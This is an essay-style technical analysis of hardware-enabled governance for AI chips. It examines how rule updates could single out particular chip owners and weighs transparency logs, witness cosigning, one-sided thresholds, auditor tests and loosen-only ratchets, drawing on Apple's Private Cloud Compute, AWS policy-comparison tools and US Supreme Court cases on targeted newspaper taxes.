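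In the other version, each chip looks up the public keys in its own table. That removes the need for approval, but the table could be identical on every chip and still leave out C's keys. A safer design would have the permanent firmware accept any chip with a certificate that the manufacturer issued at the factory, so that no later list could exclude anyone. However, the firmware would then also accept chips that someone had broken open. Excluding those chips means singling them out, which is one of the hard cases for any uniformity limit.

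### One signature and one broadcast

The key holders sign the ruleset and its version number but nothing about the receiving chip, so the whole fleet can share a release. Every chip can then check the same file, and every owner can pass it on. If C received a suspiciously strict version 8, it could publish the file, and the signatures would prove who had approved it. Apple's signature includes a random number from each chip, but a fleet-wide signature can't, so chips have to use a stored version number to prevent anyone from reinstalling old rules.

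The delivery method also affects whether an update can single out an owner. An iPhone sends its identity number before it receives an update, so the server can prepare a different one for each phone. Dalrymple proposed that authorities instead broadcast signed rulesets, perhaps every ten minutes, to chips that receive them through a data diode, a connection that physically lets data in but not out. His main purpose was to keep the update channel from leaking an owner's data or giving a dangerous AI system a way to communicate. The diode also helps keep the rules uniform, because the broadcaster receives no requests that it could answer differently for each chip.

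A broadcast alone does not guarantee that every chip receives the same file. Somebody who controls the cable into C's building could replace the broadcast version 8 with another file with equally valid signatures. The chip therefore needs evidence that other people have seen the file it is about to install.

### Public logs and independent witnesses

A transparency log provides some of that evidence. The operator adds the hash of every release to a public list and combines the hashes in pairs, then the results in pairs, until a single hash stands for the whole list. Changing or deleting an old entry would change that final hash. To prove that a release is in the log, the operator sends the chip the few hashes needed to recalculate the final one. In a log of 1,000 releases, that takes ten hashes, or 320 bytes if each is 32 bytes. The chip rejects any release that arrives without such a proof.

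Logs of this kind are widely used. Certificate Transparency records the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, and the Chrome browser relies on it. The website transparency.dev uses the term binary transparency for logs of software releases. *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* (Hof and Carle, 2017) describes a log built for APT, which installs software on many Linux computers. The system could detect back doors aimed at particular users without adding work for the software's maintainers.

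But whoever controls a log's keys can keep two versions of the log and show one of them only to C. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (Syta, Tamas and colleagues, 2015) points out that with Certificate Transparency, an attacker needs the cooperation or stolen keys of just one certificate issuer and two log operators. It proposes that devices accept a new entry only after independent witnesses have signed it. Each device stores the witnesses' public keys, so it can check their signatures offline. The witnesses check that entries have only been added to the log since they last signed it, and that no version number has two different files. They don't need to judge whether a release is good.

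The number of signatures the chip requires determines how many dishonest witnesses an attacker needs. Let n be the number of witnesses and t the number that must sign. If two conflicting files both get t signatures, at least 2t − n witnesses must have signed both, which an honest witness would never do. With 31 witnesses and 16 required signatures, a single dishonest witness could be enough if the attacker showed one file to 15 of the honest witnesses and the other file to the remaining 15. If the chip requires 21 signatures, the attacker needs 11 dishonest witnesses. *CHAINIAC* (Nikitin, Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues, 2017), a design for software updates with public logs, also requires about two-thirds of the witnesses to sign. To tolerate f dishonest witnesses, it needs at least 3f + 1 witnesses and 2f + 1 signatures.

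With the higher threshold, any 11 of the 31 witnesses could block an update by refusing to sign, even if it were an urgent security fix. It therefore matters who chooses the witnesses. In CHAINIAC the software's developers do, but key holders who chose their own witnesses could choose friends. Princeton CITP's *Apple, FBI, and Software Transparency*, a post from the university's technology policy centre, suggests other software companies, public-interest organisations, large customers and governments as witnesses. Chip owners could also serve. C would then have its own copy of the log to compare with the one its chips receive.

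Speed is not a serious obstacle. Syta and colleagues' system merges all the witnesses' signatures into one of about 100 bytes. In their tests, 8,192 simulated witnesses signed a statement in slightly over two seconds, with a 200-millisecond delay for each exchange between them. Collecting the signatures one by one became impractical beyond about 256 witnesses, but 256 would be plenty for a fleet of AI chips. Even Dalrymple's ten-minute updates would leave enough time for signing, though not for people to study a new rule before it took effect.

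People can't easily read the compiled program that a log entry identifies, so some of CHAINIAC's witnesses also rebuild each program from the published source code and compare the result. When Nikitin and colleagues tried this on 127 packages from the Linux distribution Debian, 20 produced a different hash from the one advertised. Rulesets in a restricted language would avoid most of this trouble, because the chip would interpret the same text that people read. The permanent firmware would still need checking against its source code.

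### Catching a secret second version

The key holder who wants to throttle C has two policies labeled version 8. The public one caps training at 10^25 operations, and the secret one caps it at 10^22. The secret one passes the language check because it doesn't mention C.

With a log and 31 witnesses, the key holder has to submit the secret file to at least 21 of them. The honest ones have already signed a different version 8, so they refuse, and they hold signed proof that the key holder tried to issue two files as version 8. The attempt fails unless at least 11 witnesses cooperate.

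The key holder could instead call the strict file version 9. The Princeton CITP post considers a similar trick in which a phone maker labels a back-doored release "11.2.1.1" and gives it to almost no one. The witnesses would sign it because no other file has that number, but the release would be public, and people would wonder why so few phones had received it. That publicity may be enough to deter an attack on a phone user. It would not remove the strict file from C's chips, which would have accepted version 9 like any other valid release.

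To protect C, the limit has to make version 9 apply to everyone. The permanent firmware could stop running an old ruleset a fixed number of days after a newer one appears in the log. Operating licences would also have to take their minimum version from the log, so officials could not demand version 9 from C while accepting version 8 from the others. The key holder could then throttle C only by throttling all ten owners, including its own friends. Chips may still run different versions for a few days during a staged release, and the key holder could try to prolong that period.

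The key holder might also publish version 9 and replace it an hour later with a lax version 10, hoping that C gets only the first. This would not work for long, because C could download version 10 from the public log and install it. Unlike the owner of a phone in the FBI's hands, C holds its own chips, and it wants the newest file on them whenever that file is less strict.

The log would also expose favouritism. If chips accepted extensions of an old ruleset only from the log, the self-serving signer in Aarne and Petrie's example could still issue an extension but could not keep it secret.

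### What an isolated chip cannot detect

An offline chip can still check the witnesses' signatures and confirm that enough of them saw a file. This is the main advantage over systems in which devices compare what they have seen of the log after installing an update. The Princeton CITP post explains why those systems would have failed against the FBI, which could have kept the phone offline. A malicious update could also switch off the comparison.

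The isolated chip can't determine whether a newer release exists. Hiding newer releases to keep a device on an old version is called a freeze attack. CHAINIAC's witnesses counter it by signing a statement of the latest version at least once an hour, so a device with a reasonably accurate clock can tell when the statements have stopped. Syta and colleagues describe a stronger test, in which the device sends a random number and checks that it comes back in a freshly signed statement. A chip behind a data diode can't use that test because it can't send anything.

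Designers must still decide whether a chip that detects the silence should stop working or carry on. If it stops, anyone who cuts the broadcast can shut down C. If it carries on, C can cut the broadcast to avoid a stricter rule. Designers face the same choice when a chip's operating licence runs out.

An isolated chip may also miss a change of witnesses. If attackers steal enough of the witnesses' keys, the administrators can use backup keys stored offline to appoint new witnesses, but a chip that never learns of the change will keep accepting the stolen keys. Nikitin and colleagues consider this unavoidable for any recovery method based on offline keys. A chip that has merely spent a year in a warehouse can catch up, because CHAINIAC's log links each group of witnesses to the next by signatures, and the chip can follow these links from the last group it knew to the current one.

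The chip can verify that version 9 is the official release for the whole fleet, but only attestations from other owners' chips could show that those chips are running it.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

The working system closest to a uniformity limit protects users instead of chip owners. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, published in 2024, describes servers that handle AI requests too demanding for a phone. One of its five core requirements is non-targetability, meaning that an attacker should not be able to target a particular user's data without attempting a broad compromise of the system, which people would likely notice. Another is verifiable transparency, meaning that researchers can inspect the software and confirm that the servers are running it.

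Apple meets the first requirement by hiding who is making a request. Each request carries a single-use credential that proves it is valid without linking it to a person, and a relay run by another company hides the phone's internet address. The load balancer, which suggests servers for each request, has no information it could use to send a particular user to a compromised machine. The phone then encrypts the request so that only a small group of servers can read it. Operating licences could use the same kind of anonymous credential, so that the issuer would not know which owner was asking for one.

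Apple records the hashes of all the servers' software in an append-only log, and a phone sends data only to servers whose attestations match an entry. Apple promises to publish the software itself within 90 days of logging it, or when the relevant update becomes available, whichever is sooner. A 90-day delay would be too long for AI chip rulesets that expire after about three months, because a rule could expire before outsiders could read it. The chips would have to reject any ruleset whose full text was not already public.

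Apple approves software for each specific server, so a server would accept a version made for it alone. Phones provide the check by rejecting servers that run unlogged software. An AI chip has no such outside party to protect its owner, so the chip itself would have to reject an update that singled the owner out.

In 2026 Apple extended the system to Google's data centres, where it runs on Nvidia GPUs. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the five requirements stayed the same, and protections would gradually reach their full level over a summer preview. Apple keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware involved. For parts that could leak users' data, it bases attestation on at least two sources of trust from independent vendors.

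Relying on two vendors partly answers a criticism of the original design. In *PCC*, a review based only on Apple's 2024 announcement, the security company Trail of Bits said that attestation gave users limited guarantees because Apple effectively owned the keys. AI chips could have the same weakness, since a manufacturer that issues all the attestation keys could falsely attest that C's rivals were under the same cap as C.

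The extension is good evidence that attestation and public software logs can work on Nvidia's GPUs in another company's data centre, but it does not give anyone a right to compute. Apple keeps complete control over the software, and its phones trust only what it has approved. Apple could publish a version that refused some kind of request, or stop using Google's machines, without breaking any of its five requirements.

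## Testing whether a neutral rule hits only one owner

Even if every chip runs the same ruleset and no ruleset can read an owner's name, a rule can still single out an owner by a feature that stands in for the name, which is called proxy targeting. This is easiest when a few owners hold most of the chips, because few owners will share any given feature.

### Who owns the world's AI chips

The real market is almost as concentrated as the invented fleet, in which the five largest owners hold 79% of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share alone at about 25%, equivalent to around five million Nvidia H100 chips. All Chinese companies together own just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips.

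A chip's type can also indicate who owns it. About three quarters of Google's computing power comes from TPUs, which Google designs itself, while the other four companies rely mainly on Nvidia's GPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?*. A rule that halved the speed of every TPU would therefore hurt Google far more than its largest rivals, without naming Google.

It would be just as easy to write Aarne and Petrie's example, a rule against a chip that one state mainly uses. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, Chinese companies bought the vast majority of the chips that Nvidia and AMD designed to comply with US export controls, such as Nvidia's H20. A rule against the H20 would in practice mainly affect China.

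Even a rule with no hidden purpose can mainly affect one country. About 72% of the AI computing power delivered since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), so a cap on very large clusters would probably affect American companies most. Aarne and Petrie doubt that anyone can define neutrality precisely, so a designer who wants to detect neutral-looking rules aimed at particular owners needs something easier to measure, such as the number of owners a rule affects.

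### Four features can separate ten owners

A key holder who wants to tell n owners apart by yes-or-no features needs at least log₂(n) of them, because each feature can at best halve the number of remaining candidates. For ten owners, log₂(10) is about 3.3, so four features can be enough. Suppose the owners in the invented fleet differ as follows:

| Feature | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
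|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 80,000 chips | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | no |
| Newest chip model | yes | yes | no | no | no | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Fast connections | yes | no | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Mostly 8-bit arithmetic | no | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no | yes | yes | no |

No two columns in the table are the same, so some combination of the four features identifies each owner. To single out C, the key holder starts by limiting the rule to clusters of over 80,000 chips, which leaves A to E. Excluding the newest chip model leaves C, D and E. Requiring fast connections removes D, and requiring mostly 8-bit arithmetic (calculations with short, less precise numbers) removes E. The rule then caps training at 10^22 operations for any cluster that meets all four conditions. It throttles only C, even though each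 feature divides the owners into groups of at least four and an official could give a technical reason for each condition.

Having more owners in the fleet would not help much. Ten well-chosen features could tell 1,000 owners apart, and each further doubling of the number of owners would require only one more feature.

### What one-sided thresholds prevent

A single numeric feature may be enough to single out an owner. A rule that caps training at 10^22 operations in clusters of 140,000 to 160,000 chips affects only C, which has 150,000. If rules could set only one-sided thresholds, with the stricter treatment always for larger clusters, the key holder couldn't throttle C without also throttling every owner with a larger cluster.

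To state this exactly, let cap(n) be the largest training run that a ruleset allows on a cluster of n chips. The thresholds are one-sided if

cap(m) ≥ cap(n) whenever m < n.

The band rule breaks this condition because B, with 190,000 chips, keeps a cap of 10^25 while C, with 150,000, is limited to 10^22. The condition also rules out the earlier trick of raising the cap for clusters smaller and larger than C's but not for C's.

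The permanent firmware can enforce the condition without information about who owns what. The restricted rule language would include "block if", "at least", "and" and "or", but would leave out "less than", "not" and "allow if". In such a language, making a job bigger can turn a permitted job into a blocked one but never the reverse. The designer would have to decide in advance which direction is stricter for each entry, including yes-or-no entries such as whether an auditor has inspected the data.

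The table shows how many chips a key holder would have to throttle to reach a given owner. Both these figures and the condition are worked out here for the invented fleet and do not come from the flexHEG reports.

| Target | Owners affected | Chips affected | Chips affected per chip of the target's |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 240,000 | 1.0 |
| B | A and B | 430,000 | 2.3 |
| C | A to C | 580,000 | 3.9 |
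| E | A to E | 790,000 | 8.8 |
| J | all ten | 1,000,000 | 50.0 |

Throttling C now means throttling 580,000 chips in total instead of 150,000. The smallest owners get the most protection, but A, the largest, gets none because a threshold of 200,000 chips still applies only to A.

But A can avoid being singled out by disconnecting 50,000 chips from its main cluster. That leaves 190,000 chips, the same number as in B's cluster, so any threshold that applies to A also applies to B. A loses about a fifth of its largest cluster but can still use the disconnected chips for separate work.

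The protection weakens when rules can combine several features. Suppose C's connections are faster than those of A and B. A rule against clusters with at least 150,000 chips and connections at least as fast as C's is one-sided on both features, yet it affects only C. One-sided rules can isolate an owner whenever no other owner matches or exceeds it on every feature the rules can use. Adding an entry to the record may therefore make it possible to single out another owner. A chip's model name is especially risky to include because model names have no natural order, so it would be safer to give the ruleset the chip's speed instead. A rule about speed would treat a TPU and an equally fast Nvidia chip alike.

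### Two taxes on large newspapers

Two American states have passed taxes with size thresholds that applied to a few newspapers, and the Supreme Court struck down both. In July 1934 Louisiana put a 2% tax on the advertising income of publications with a circulation above 20,000 copies a week. Nine publishers of 13 newspapers had to pay. The tax exempted 120 weeklies and four competing dailies whose circulation was just below the threshold.

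Twelve of the 13 newspapers criticized Huey Long, the politician behind the tax, while many of the smaller papers supported him, according to Encyclopedia.com's article *Grosjean v. American Press Co., Inc*. Long and the state's governor had called the measure "a tax on lying" in a circular to legislators.

In *Grosjean v. American Press Co.* (1936), the U.S. Supreme Court relied on freedom of the press, which the Fourteenth Amendment's due process clause protects against the states. The Court called the tax a "deliberate and calculated device" to limit the circulation of information. It also found the form of the tax suspicious because liability depended on a paper's circulation instead of how much advertising it carried. The Court did not decide whether the tax denied the publishers equal protection.

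Louisiana's threshold was one-sided, so firmware that required only one-sided thresholds would have accepted an equivalent rule for chips. Long didn't need an upper limit to target his critics, because they happened to own the biggest papers.

The second tax came from Minnesota, which in 1971 began taxing the ink and paper used in publications. From 1974 it exempted the first $100,000 of ink and paper each publication used in a year. That year only 11 publishers, with 14 of the state's 388 paid-circulation newspapers, owed anything. The Minneapolis Star and Tribune Company paid $608,634 of the $893,355 collected, or 68%, while six of the other publishers paid less than $8,000 each. In 1975 the company again paid about two thirds of the total.

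The company sued for a refund, and in *Minneapolis Star* (1983) the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in its favour under the First Amendment. The Court found no evidence of a bad motive apart from the structure of the tax, and held that a tax could violate the First Amendment without one. It objected to a special tax on the press and, separately, to an exemption that left only a handful of publishers paying. Minnesota argued that large publishers could better afford the tax, but it had given small businesses in other industries no comparable exemption.

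*Minneapolis Star* is the more useful precedent for a designer because the Court judged the tax by its structure and by who paid it, both of which outsiders can check. It did not have to establish what the legislators intended. However, the Court had records of actual payments, whereas anyone who tests a chip rule before it takes effect has to predict whom it will affect.

Neither case would automatically protect a chip owner, because both rested on freedom of the press. The Court has also long let governments apply general economic regulations even to newspapers.

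### Jackson's argument for general laws

Ordinary businesses have had less success against rules that treat them differently from others. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Railway Express Agency v. New York* (1949), a delivery company challenged a traffic rule that banned advertising on vehicles but let owners advertise their own business. The company sold advertising space on the sides of its roughly 1,900 trucks in New York City, and it argued that an advertisement was equally distracting whoever owned the truck. The Court upheld the rule, saying the city could reasonably have judged the two kinds of advertising to be different.

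Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result but wrote a separate opinion in favour of general laws. He argued that the best practical guarantee against arbitrary government is to make officials impose on everyone the rules they want to impose on a minority. Officials who can choose a few targets escape the political retribution they would face if the rules affected more people. For example, he noted that a ban on all vehicle advertising would have met opposition from New York's great newspapers, which used such advertising extensively.

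The judges in *Minneapolis Star* cited Jackson's opinion to support a similar argument that a government is unlikely to ruin one group of taxpayers if it has to impose the same burden on everybody else.

This is the best argument for one-sided thresholds, but it depends on the others affected having enough influence to make officials face consequences. In the invented fleet, the threshold that reaches C also affects A and B but no one else. If both are foreign companies, or if the key holder would like to weaken all three, their anger may not harm the key holder. Even a rule that throttled the whole fleet would directly affect only ten companies, and voters might not mind. Aarne and Petrie suggest that some major multinational companies could negotiate their own votes on updates, but that would help an owner like A more than one like J.

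Jackson's vote also shows how easily an official can justify a distinction. He warned that equal protection would mean little if "any conceivable difference" were enough to avoid it, but he accepted the exception for owners' own advertisements because he saw a real difference between acting for oneself and acting for hire. A capable engineer could probably find an equally defensible difference between C's cluster and everyone else's.

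### Tests of whom a rule affects

A one-sided rule can still single out an owner, so a designer could add tests of the rule's coverage. The pass marks in this table are only examples, and no existing AI chip applies any of these tests to updates.

| Test | Example of a pass mark | Who could run it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of owners | The update binds at least three | Auditors with a register of owners |
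| Largest share | No owner bears more than half the burden | Auditors with the register and records of use |
| Key holder's own chips | The update binds chips in every signer's country | Inspectors appointed by the other signers |
| Notice | The rule is public for 30 days before it starts | The chip |

A chip that cannot read its owner's name cannot count the owners an update affects, so it would have to rely on outside signatures for the first three tests. Auditors could apply the old and new rulesets to each cluster in a register and list the owners who would lose something. If the update passed, they would sign a statement saying so, and the chip's permanent firmware would reject any ruleset without enough of these signatures.

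Auditors are another group that someone could capture. Unlike a transparency log's witnesses, they would have to judge what a rule does. Captured auditors could approve a rule aimed at C or block one that everybody needed. A key holder could also use their register to find a feature that only C has. The flexHEG reports already expect a registry, which could save the auditors much of the work of compiling one, but somebody would have to protect it.

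**Counting owners.** The auditors need a definition of which owners an update binds. A cap that J could never reach should not count as a restriction on J. Let K_w be the jobs that owner w's hardware could finish within, say, 90 days, and let P_w(R) again be the jobs that ruleset R allows w to run. An update from R to R′ binds w if

K_w ∩ P_w(R) ⊄ P_w(R′),

meaning that at least one job that w could run before is no longer allowed. With a minimum of three owners, the band rule fails because it binds only C, and a threshold of 200,000 chips fails because it binds only A. A threshold of 150,000 passes. When an update loosens the rules, the auditors should instead count the owners who gain nothing, so that a key holder could not leave out C alone.

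A test that only requires a minimum number of affected owners is easy to defeat by adding trivial restrictions on other owners. Minnesota's tax would have passed such a test because it affected 11 publishers, even though most of them paid very little. Louisiana's tax, which affected nine, would also have passed.

The count also depends on knowing who ultimately owns each company. Haslam (2026) reports in *Two Californian Nvidia AI chip customers are really Chinese-owned* that two of Nvidia's Californian customers had Chinese parent companies, and that one had changed its name after the US government blacklisted its parent. A key holder could use such front companies to make one target look like three.

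Rented chips cause a similar problem without any deception. Epoch AI's ownership data assign rented computing power to the cloud company that provides it. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, so a rule aimed at the clusters OpenAI uses could bind three owners and pass the test. Auditors would have to count the main users as well as the owners. The list of owners is also incomplete, because Epoch AI attributes a significant minority of the world's computing power to unspecified "Other" customers.

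**Limiting one owner's share.** A limit on any one owner's share of a rule's burden would have caught Minnesota's tax, because one company paid 68% of it. If auditors measure the burden by the number of chips affected, a threshold that reaches only A and B puts 56% of it on A and fails a limit of one half. Extending the threshold to C reduces A's share to 41%, which passes. The limit cannot be very strict, because A owns 24% of the fleet and a limit of 20% would forbid even a rule that affected every chip equally. In the real world, a limit below Google's share of about 25% would have the same effect.

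The number of chips is a crude measure of burden, though, because a cap on training doesn't affect an owner that only runs finished models. The justices in *Minneapolis Star* disagreed about whether courts could compare burdens accurately. The majority thought courts were poorly equipped to do this for different taxes and did not want press freedom to depend on such calculations. Justice Byron White replied that the Court had often made them in cases about interstate commerce and taxes on the federal government's business.

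Chip auditors might have better evidence than the judges did. Guarantee processors could apply a proposed rule to their logs for the previous 90 days and sign a statement of how much work it would have blocked, without revealing what the work was. But the logs would not include a training run that C planned for next month, which might be what the key holder wanted to stop.

**Including the key holder's own chips** comes closest of the four tests to Jackson's argument, because it makes officials bear some of the burden themselves. It might also have caught Louisiana's tax, which spared the many small papers that supported Long. An inspector would check that the rule restricts clusters in each signing country and compare the size of the restrictions, so that a government could not pass by restricting only a few idle chips of its own. A government with little AI industry could still sign harsh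 rules while losing little itself. The test would also do little for a company whose own government wanted to throttle it, because that company's chips would count towards the government's share.

The chip can enforce a notice period by itself. Its permanent firmware compares the date the log's witnesses signed the release with the rule's start date, and does not apply the rule before the notice period ends. With 30 days' notice, C could show other owners what the band rule would do, rearrange its cluster or go to court.

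Thirty days would probably be too short for a court to decide the case, since Anthropic waited almost six months for its first final judgment. A six-month notice period would give an owner a better chance of a ruling, but it would delay every restriction on a newly discovered danger by half a year. If the key holders could shorten the period in an emergency, they could declare an emergency to throttle C.

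## Building a chip that accepts only looser rules

Auditors can misjudge whom a rule affects, and they can come under a key holder's influence. A loosen-only limit, or ratchet, rejects every new restriction, whoever it would affect, so auditors don't need to judge new restrictions. A designer can build a ratchet either by letting owners decline updates or by having the chip compare new rules with the old ones.

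### Letting owners decline updates

Voluntary updates are the simpler design. The key holders publish signed rulesets, and owners install the ones they want. An owner will usually ignore an update that only adds restrictions, so Aarne and Petrie consider this design a ratchet in practice, meaning that the rules only get looser. Voluntary updates would also protect owners from later rules that, for example, made their chips report to an outside server.

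The flexHEG design would need two changes. Rulesets could no longer expire after three months, and operating licences could no longer require a minimum version, because an expiry date or a minimum version would force owners to update.

If updates are voluntary, the chip doesn't need to evaluate the rules, because the owner decides whether a new version is worth installing. The owner can even accept an update that loosens one rule and adds another, such as one that raises the training limit but requires a safety test.

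But owners are not always free to refuse an update. A key holder could bundle a lower training limit with a fix for a flaw that exposes the owner's models to theft. Once the owner installed the update, rollback protection would prevent a return to the old version. A government could also order companies in its territory to install a stricter ruleset. Owners might also need a new version to work with others. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips used for research could share advanced models only with chips that can attest to a recent enough version. An owner who kept the old version would lose no computing power but might lose access to the best models.

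If the chip compares the rulesets, it can reject a stricter one even when the owner tries to install it. Neither the bundled repair nor the government order would then work. Owners could still choose among the updates the chip accepts.

### What the chip has to compare

The comparison is easy if an update changes only the numbers in a settings file. The designer records which direction is looser for each number, and the chip accepts a new file only if every number has stayed the same or moved in that direction. A higher cap on operations is looser, and so is a shorter waiting period. Petrie and Aarne propose a waiting period to stop developers from splitting a large training run into smaller ones. Data from outside could enter a job only if someone could show that it had existed for, say, three months. With a cap of 10^26 operations, a developer would need ten restarts and at least 30 months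 to reach 10^27. Cutting the wait to one month would reduce that minimum to ten months, so it counts as loosening.

Rules with conditions are harder to compare, because two rulesets can look different and allow exactly the same jobs. Let P₇(x) mean that version 7 allows job x, and P₈(x) that version 8 does. The chip has to determine whether any job at all satisfies

P₇(x) ∧ ¬P₈(x),

which means that version 7 allows the job and version 8 blocks it. If such a job exists, the update takes something away and the chip rejects it.

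Suppose version 7 blocks training above 10^26 operations. The table shows three possible versions of the next update.

| Version 8 | A job it newly blocks | A job it newly allows | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises the cap to 10^27 | None | 5 × 10^26 operations | Accepted |
| Lowers the cap to 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 operations | None | Rejected |
| Raises the cap to 10^27 but requires a safety test above 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 operations, untested | 5 × 10^26 operations, tested | Rejected |

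The chip rejects the update with the safety test because each ruleset allows some runs that the other blocks. Most owners might welcome the update, but the chip can't weigh what they gain against what they lose. The key holders could get much of what they want by requiring the test only above 10^26 operations. Version 7 already blocked every run of that size, tested or not, so the revised update takes away no existing permissions and passes. A ratchet therefore lets key holders attach conditions only to new permissions.

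### Amazon's tools for comparing policies

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, already automates this kind of comparison. Its customers write policies that set who may read or change their files, and a mistake can expose private data to the public. AWS built a tool called Zelkova that turns two policies into logical formulas and gives them to a solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. Zelkova then reports whether the first policy is more permissive than the second, less permissive, equivalent or incomparable. These four answers cover the three updates in the table and a rewrite that changes nothing.

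Backes, Bolignano and colleagues (2018) reported in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* that AWS ran Zelkova between a few million and tens of millions of times a day. In a sample of one million questions, it answered 99% within 160 milliseconds. Some questions were too hard for it, and small changes in wording could turn a quickly solved problem into one that never finished. When Zelkova can't solve a question, it returns "unknown". A chip would have to treat that result as a rejection. Otherwise, a key holder could hide a restriction in a ruleset too complicated for the solver.

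AWS offers a check, CheckNoNewAccess, that looks for anything an updated policy allows and the existing one did not. A ratchet needs the same comparison with the policies swapped.

Cedar, a newer policy language from AWS, avoids most of the "unknown" answers by leaving out features that would make policies hard to analyse. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) showed in *Cedar* that its comparisons are sound, meaning that if the tool finds no lost permission, there is none, and complete, meaning that any lost permission it reports is real. A ratchet needs soundness to protect owners and completeness to avoid rejecting good updates. In tests on three sample applications, typical comparisons took between 45 and 134 milliseconds on a server. A guarantee processor would be slower, but it would only have to make the comparison once per update.

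The tool can also catch unintended restrictions. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* gives the example of a photo-sharing service that splits one policy into three to make it more readable. The new version looks equivalent, but the tool shows that it is less permissive, because a rule against viewing private photos now also applies to their owners.

The restricted rule language from the earlier sections would need no solver at all. Each of its lines blocks jobs that reach certain thresholds, and making a job bigger can never turn a blocked job into a permitted one. Every line in a new ruleset therefore has a smallest job that it blocks. The chip can run the old ruleset on that job. If the old ruleset blocks it too, it also blocks every larger job, so the line adds no restriction. If the old ruleset allows it, the chip rejects the update and can show the owner the job as evidence. An update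 with 20 lines would require 20 such tests. (The flexHEG reports contain no such check. It follows from the one-sided thresholds.)

Key holders could use the same kind of check while drafting an update. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model writes Cedar policies and a verifier tests them against "floors", sets of requests that the policy must allow. When a draft fails, the verifier gives the model a request that the draft wrongly blocks. The system produced a passing policy in all 221 of the paper's benchmark tasks. For a ratchet, the floor would be the set of requests that the old ruleset allows.

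None of these checks works if an update can change what the words in a rule mean. In an example from Vatsa and colleagues, a musician wants to share an album with her band. If the system records "band member" as a general role, members of any band can download the album, and no later check can detect the mistake. On an AI chip, an update could leave the text of the rule unchanged, including the cap of 10^26, but start counting each 8-bit operation as ten. A run of 2 × 10^25 such operations would then exceed the cap. Ordinary updates therefore must not be able to change the definitions or the code that does the counting.

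### Arbitrary programs and proofs

Key holders might want to write rulesets as ordinary programs, which can express far more than a restricted language. However, no method can compare the permissiveness of every pair of programs. Suppose version 8 copies version 7 but also runs one step of another program, Q, for each operation in a job, and blocks the job if Q finishes. If jobs can be of any size, version 8 is as permissive as version 7 only if Q never finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every possible Q. In practice jobs have a maximum size, so the chip could run Q to see whether it finishes within that limit, but with a cap of 10^26 operations this could take 10^26 steps.

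Petrie and Aarne discuss this problem for checks on an owner's programs. They point out that a chip can avoid it by logging the operations a program performs instead of predicting them. But a log can't help with a ratchet, because a ratchet has to compare the rules for every possible job, including jobs that nobody has run.

Shipping the update with a proof that version 8 blocks nothing new could help. Finding the proof may be very difficult for the key holders, but the chip only has to check each step. If they can't find one, the chip rejects the update, even if it is harmless.

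Researchers have built a system like this for Linux, the operating system on most servers. Linux lets users load small programs into its core after an automatic safety check, which sometimes rejects safe programs. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives the example of a program that writes two records into an 800-byte space. The second record can use only the space left by the first, so together they always fit. The safety check tracks the starting point and the length separately, so it calculates that the second record might end at byte 1,600 and rejects the program. A 33-step proof of only 852 bytes shows that this can't happen. To produce it, a solver on the user's side assumes that the program breaks the rule and derives a contradiction. For a ratchet, the key holders would assume that some job satisfies P₇(x) ∧ ¬P₈(x) and derive a contradiction.

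The chip must work out what needs proving from the ruleset it already has and the one it has just received. Otherwise a key holder could attach a valid proof about two other rulesets. *Proof-Carrying Hardware via IC3* (2014) uses this precaution for circuit designs. The customer combines the delivered design with their own safety requirement, then checks the supplier's proof against the result. *Some Issues on Incremental Abstraction-Carrying Code* considers updates to code that the receiver has already validated, which earlier systems handled by checking the whole program again.

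The program that checks the proofs must be free of errors. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in an earlier proof checker for Linux, which had about 5,000 lines of code. In some places the checker accepted the user's conclusion without checking the step, so an attacker could forge a proof that a dangerous program was safe. On an AI chip, a bug like this would let a key holder pass off a new restriction as a loosening. Cai and colleagues' replacement, Keel, comes with a mathematical proof that it accepts only valid arguments. Its running time and memory use grow in proportion to the size of the input, so an attacker can't stall it with a proof designed to run forever. Keel's correctness still depends on the compiler that translates it into machine code.

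### A higher limit for one chip model

A ratchet that works perfectly can still help a key holder favour some owners over others. In the invented fleet, A, B, F and G together own 550,000 chips of the newest model, and the other six owners have 450,000 older chips. Suppose version 8 raises the training cap to 10^27 operations for the newest model and leaves it at 10^26 for older chips. No owner loses a permission, so every chip accepts the update.

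B can now train a model with ten times as much computation as C. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the computation used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, a tenfold difference is about 17 months of growth. C could catch up by buying newer chips, but if C is a foreign company, the same government might not let it import them.

The ratchet also makes the favour permanent, because later officials can't lower B's cap again. They can restore equality only by raising the cap for C and the other five owners. If they have since learned that runs of 10^27 operations are dangerous, they have to choose between leaving the unfairness in place and letting six more owners do such runs. It would therefore make sense to require more signatures for loosening a rule than for other changes.

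A ratchet therefore also needs uniformity. Withholding serial numbers would not stop the rule above, because that rule depends on the chip model. The designer would also need one-sided thresholds, meaning that rules would use chip speed instead of the model name and always set the stricter limit on faster chips. Nobody could then write a rule that raised the cap for fast chips alone. A key holder could still raise the cap for slow chips alone, but owners of fast chips could qualify by running them more slowly.

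### Flaws that nobody can force owners to fix

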